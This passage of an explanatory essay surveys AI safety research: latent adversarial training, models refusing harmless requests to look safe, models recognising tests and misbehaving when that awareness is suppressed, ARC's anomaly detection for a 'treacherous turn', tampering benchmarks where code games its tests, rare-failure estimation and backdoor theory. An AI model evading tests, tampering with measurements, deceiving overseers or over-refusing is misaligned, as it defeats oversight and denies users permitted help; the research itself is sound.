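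| What a low score means | Unacceptable behaviour is improbable in use | The search found no change within the bound that makes the chosen reply likely |

These substitutions make the method practical, because a computer can calculate a length and a loss in a fraction of a second. They also remove the link between a low score and safety. A description such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048" covers every document that contains them, however strange. A bound of ε covers only activations close to those of some training prompt. If a real document moved the agent's activations further than that, training would not have covered that case.

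Three extra assumptions could recover a guarantee: every input the model meets in use produces activations within ε of those of some training input, the same output is acceptable for both inputs, and step 2 always finds the worst change. A low training loss would then carry over to every input in use. Neither team claims that these assumptions hold, and there is no known way to check the first for language models.

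The loss is also much narrower than the overseer's judgement, because it covers only the replies that the experimenters wrote down. The overseer was supposed to recognise any kind of unacceptable behaviour, including kinds nobody had listed.

### A narrow range of misbehaviour

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, showed how much this narrowness matters. The usual adversary pushes a model towards one fixed harmful reply, or removes a single direction in its activations associated with refusing, so the model trains against much the same misbehaviour each time. But users have obtained harmful answers as role-play, computer code and hypothetical scenarios, and in other languages.

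Their adversary learns many directions at once, without a target reply. It adds each direction to the activations of an early layer and records the average shift this causes in a later layer, where the model's decision to refuse or comply forms. It then adjusts the directions to maximise the nuclear norm of the table of shifts, which is large when the shifts are long and point in different directions. For example, two shifts of length 3 have a nuclear norm of about 4.2 if they point the same way and 6 if they are at right angles. After the search, different directions produced different kinds of harmful reply, such as code or role-play, although nobody had specified these kinds. The model is then trained to refuse under all of the directions.

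The table shows harmfulness scores for Qwen2.5-7B, where lower is safer. The last row gives the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

| Test | No defence | Latent training with a target | Latent training with diverse directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-optimised text | 49.9 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| Other languages | 15.8 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| Requests disguised as code | 23.3 | 19.9 | 6.3 |
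| Harmless requests refused | 5.6% | 21.5% | 12.5% |

The older method removed 86% of the harm from attacks using machine-optimised text, but only 15% of the harm from requests disguised as code. The pattern was similar on two other models, where it removed 14% and 12% of the harm from the disguised requests. Testing only the first kind of attack would have greatly overstated how well the method works.

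The gain in robustness seems to come from the variety of the directions. When Chen and colleagues kept only the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions, the model was as robust as with all of them. They acknowledge that their method still adds fixed directions to the activations, so it explores only a finite number of small departures from normal processing. The method extends coverage but does not show that it is complete.

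In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) raise the related concern that earlier latent training may fit the categories of harm it is later tested on. They trained a model to disagree with statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", while an adversary pushed the model's activations towards agreeing. The training set contained 66 statements and no harmful requests, yet attacks on the resulting model almost never succeeded.

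Their results also show how a model can look safe by refusing too much. The original model refused 53% of a set of harmless prompts that seem toxic, theirs refused 66%, and one with standard latent training refused 99%. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, found a similar drawback. Latent training reached higher peak safety than their own method on three of four models, but it fixes the balance between safety and usefulness during training, whereas their method lets developers adjust it afterwards. Christiano had asked for a standard of acceptable behaviour that doesn't make a task much harder, and refusing nearly every suspicious-looking request doesn't meet that condition.

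### Suppressing the awareness of a test

AI companies now also change models' activations in safety tests. A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only then, and a more realistic test helps only until the model learns to recognise it too. Testers can instead look for the activations that represent "this is a test", suppress them, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

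*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes can reliably detect from a model's activations whether it is being tested. The experimenters also tried to stop models from deliberately underperforming by changing their activations. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction had almost no effect. Using features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into more interpretable parts, worked moderately better.

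Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, includes such tests on scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave and on longer simulated conversations. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, representations of ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed them, the model was much less likely to mention being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

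Anthropic has since repeated the test on other models, with mixed results. In Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, suppression increased cooperation with human misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that model's system card. In Claude Opus 4.7, suppression raised deception more than it had in earlier models. Later system cards suggest that the problem is growing. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. It also reports that Mythos 5 doesn't always put this awareness into words, so reading its reasoning isn't enough to detect it.

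These tests come close to the original purpose of a pseudo-input, because developers badly want to examine how a model behaves on inputs it doesn't take for tests, and they may be unable to construct such inputs. It isn't clear that Anthropic's researchers took the idea from latent adversarial training. Transformer calls the technique activation steering, which has its own literature. The 2024 papers connect the two lines of work. Casper and colleagues suggested using latent attacks to evaluate models as well as to train them, and Sheshadri and colleagues discuss steering as related research, noting that nobody they knew of had trained models to withstand it.

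This differs from latent adversarial training in two ways. The testers choose a direction because of what it represents, whereas the adversary takes whatever direction raises the loss. They also measure the model's behaviour without training on the result, which avoids rewarding the model for representing the same information somewhere else.

The results can still mislead in both directions. If a model misbehaves more under suppression, it may have been hiding something, or the change may have damaged its judgement in general. Comparing the results with those of random changes of the same size, as Casper and colleagues did, would help to separate these explanations. If the model's behaviour stays the same, the testers may have suppressed a representation that it doesn't rely on. That could easily happen, since in the 2025 experiment with probes, the direction that best revealed awareness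 of a test had almost no influence on what the models did.

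## Anomaly detection and estimates of rare failure

Latent adversarial training became practical by dropping the need for an overseer who understands a model well enough to estimate how likely it is to fail. ARC still wants that estimate and is trying to calculate it. Its researchers want to explain how a network produces its behaviour, then use the explanation to predict what the network would do on untested inputs.

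### Assuming independence

A proof would be the most reliable kind of explanation, but nobody can prove much about a large network. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposed using heuristic arguments instead. A heuristic argument proceeds step by step like a proof, but it arrives at a best guess and may assume that two things are unrelated until someone points out a connection.

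Their main example is twin primes, which are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near one billion, about one number in 20.7 is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold for about one x in 430. But a large prime is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. The other known corrections partly offset this, so the final estimate is 32% higher, or about one in 325.

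For x and x + 1, the same assumption also gives one in 430, but the right answer is zero because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. We could not have seen this from the first estimate. A heuristic argument reflects only the connections that people have noticed so far, whereas a proof has to rule out any others.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that takes any quantity and any set of heuristic arguments about it, and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. They listed six properties the program should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, and knew of no program that had them all. Even a good program would sometimes give a worse estimate after receiving a valid new argument.

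### Right outputs for the wrong reasons

ARC's first use for such arguments was mechanistic anomaly detection. Researchers would explain why a model behaves as it does on inputs where they trust it, then check whether the same explanation covers each new input. In the vault example, the predicted footage normally shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief has faked the footage, a different computation produces the same picture, and the detector raises an alarm. The detector doesn't have to translate the AI's concepts into human ones, but someone still has to find out whether the unusual reason is harmful. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, described the hope that such alarms would warn of a "treacherous turn", when a model that has behaved well turns against its developers.

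To test the idea, Redwood Research assembled four datasets, described in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). Each example has several yes/no measurements that indicate whether something good happened. The measurements are always right in the trusted examples, but in the untrusted ones they are sometimes all "yes" when the truth is "no". The detector has to score these fake successes below the real ones without access to the true labels.

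One dataset consists of short programs with test cases. Suppose a function should add two numbers, and the tests check that 1 + 1 gives 2 and 2 + 2 gives 4. A function that doubles its first number passes both tests but is wrong.

Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried several ways of turning it into a tampering detector. One of the best was a probe that learned to recognise examples where the measurements disagree, which suggests that someone tampered with some of them and missed the others. The ceiling in the table is the performance of a model trained on the true labels.

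| Dataset | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Python code that protects or steals a "Diamond" object | CodeGen, 350 million weights | Four methods beat simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Pythia, 1.4 billion | Three methods beat the baselines but stay far below the ceiling |
| Texts edited according to a list of conditions | MPT, 7 billion | Two methods beat the baselines but stay below the ceiling |
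| Programs with test cases | CodeGen, 2 billion | The new methods do worse than the baselines |

(On the diamond code, the paper's text puts all four methods well short of the ceiling, while its summary table puts them close to it.)

The failure on test cases matters most in practice, because that dataset is the closest to a problem developers will soon face, but it may be weak evidence about the methods. The model predicted individual test results with an AUROC of only 0.77, so it may have been unable to distinguish the programs that cheated. The experimenters also wrote the tampering themselves, whereas the concern is tampering that an AI discovers in training. Finally, the detectors all relied on probes and fine-tuning rather than an explanation of the model's behaviour, so the benchmark tests whether tampering leaves some trace in a model's activations, which is a weaker idea than ARC's.

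Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI also tried anomaly detection on their models that answer wrongly when the prompt mentions Bob. Their detector flagged the untruthful answers with an AUROC of 0.94. But all of those answers came from prompts that mentioned Bob, so the difference it had to detect was unusually consistent.

The theory is less developed than even these experiments. In a 2026 overview, a researcher at ARC writes that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is "mostly on the back burner".

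### Probabilities too small to sample

The second use is estimating how often a model would do something catastrophic. If it does so on one input in a hundred million, a developer who tries 65,536 inputs will almost certainly never see it happen.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied this with transformers of one, two and four layers. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, Wu and Hilton used a token that the model ranks first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They found the true frequencies by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs, then gave each estimation method roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs.

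Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where the target is more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a search finds a distribution that produces the target in 100 of 1,000 runs, and each of those 100 inputs is 100,000 times rarer in the original distribution. The estimate is then (100/1,000) ÷ 100,000, or one in a million.

Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, uses the presumption of independence. It splits each recorded set of final activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs. Suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusual, each in a specific way that occurs in one in 10,000 inputs. Among 65,536 inputs, about six or seven have the unusual first part and about as many have the unusual second part, but probably none has both. Recombining the parts gives 4.3 billion pairs, of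 which about 43 produce the target. The method therefore estimates the target's probability as one in a hundred million without needing an input that triggers it.

The table gives each method's average loss. A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
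| Bell curve fitted to the target's score | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, each position separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, whole input | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but it has to find inputs that produce the target. Training a model to lower such an estimate is therefore much the same as ordinary adversarial training, which can't reach the bill-paying agent's hidden rule. Wu and Hilton use SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits, to show how a probability can be estimated without finding such an input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the bits as independent and random gives that output a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. In their experiments, however, the independence assumption limited recombination, which improved with many more runs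 but levelled off while still worse than importance sampling.

These scores also overstate how well every method works. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because many estimates were zero, which would make the loss infinite. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer wouldn't have the true probabilities. They scored the raw estimates with a loss that stays finite at zero and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets.

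Parulekar and Liu's own method works in stages, each of which keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target and generates more like them. If a tenth of the activations pass each of eight stages, the estimate is one in a hundred million. When the loss weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat the others on the one- and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates heavily, recombination did best because it tends to overestimate. Underestimating the chance of a catastrophe is more dangerous than overestimating it, so recombination might be safer despite being less accurate. The new method also draws activations from a fitted distribution that can miss real ones, and Parulekar and Liu trace some severe underestimates to this.

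All these targets are single tokens, which a developer could filter out. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviours people worry about involve long outputs or actions in the world.

### When a model can hide its mechanism

A network might also contain a rule that no inspection reveals. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this in the worst case, as a game:

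1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f that answers 0 or 1.
2. A referee draws a random trigger x* from the distribution.
3. The attacker builds a second function, f*, that gives a different answer on x* but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function's full description. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it could make the clean and backdoored functions look symmetrical. A real model's trigger needn't be random, so the defender's task might be harder in reality than in the game.

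A defender with unlimited computing power can repeatedly relearn the function from small samples of its answers, use each relearned version to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and take a majority vote. The relearned versions usually lack the backdoor. This works when ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions of the permitted kind can produce every possible pattern of answers. The chance of failure is proportional to dε. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a billion, the chance of failure is around one in a million.

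Real defenders have limited time. Christiano and colleagues prove that if the attacker may use any circuit of polynomial size, no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing. The proof needs two unproved assumptions:

- One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.
- Indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that an efficient program can scramble circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits with the same behaviour.

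One-way functions couldn't exist if P equalled NP. OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, which Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* in October 2026, doesn't show that P equals NP. The theorem requires only that polynomial-time attacks fail, and a 3-SAT algorithm can be faster than exponential time but still slower than polynomial time. The evidence for obfuscation is a 2021 construction from narrower assumptions that cryptographers have studied closely, though a future attack could still break one of those assumptions.

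Some kinds of function, such as decision trees, are much easier to defend. A decision tree checks one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf at depth 30 or more. A backdoor that changes very few outputs has to involve a deep leaf, so the defender only needs to check the depth of the leaf that the suspicious input reaches. This takes no longer than running the tree once and requires no relearning.

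The impossibility result concerns circuits that an attacker builds, and it doesn't show that gradient descent would produce such a circuit. ARC plans for the worst case anyway. Its researchers now intend to record each new structure as it forms in the weights during training, because extracting it from the finished network may be infeasible.

### Calculating instead of sampling

ARC's recent work tries to do this for the simplest networks first. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any architecture, some calculation from the weights estimates average behaviour at least as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. The calculation must not assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour, because that assumption would fail for a model that behaves well only on test inputs.

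Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) report the main success so far in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They study multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, with random weights and random inputs. Their method starts with a statistical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running any input through the network. It tracks averages, correlations and some higher-order terms that measure departures from a bell curve.

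For networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they included fourth-order terms. The method was especially good at rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it had a typical error under 30% for events that occur once in 570,000 inputs, whereas sampling with that budget is worse than guessing that the probability is zero.

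Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small random network to imitate another one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only for random networks and training makes a network less random. Their theorem guarantees that, for a fixed depth and certain activation functions, the estimates have a smaller error than sampling when the network is wide enough. But this holds only on average over random weights, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the worst case or for trained networks.

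In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened a contest to improve these methods. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* lists a prize pool of at least $100,000. The contest also uses random networks. Its host, AIcrowd, describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and calls them "remarkably hard".

ARC still needs a way to feed the structure it observes during training into its estimates. According to the 2026 overview, ARC's researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this. They also need a way to handle real-world inputs, which no formula describes, and a mathematical definition of the catastrophe whose probability they want to reduce. The discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises another difficulty. A model's scheming may contribute nothing to its performance in training, so a method that explains only good performance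 could overlook it, while one that explains everything would waste effort on irrelevant details. A commenter who has since rejoined ARC says it had much clearer, though not necessarily more comforting, answers in 2026 than a year earlier.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano divides the programme into two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but he sees a less than 50% chance that finding such explanations is tractable. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.
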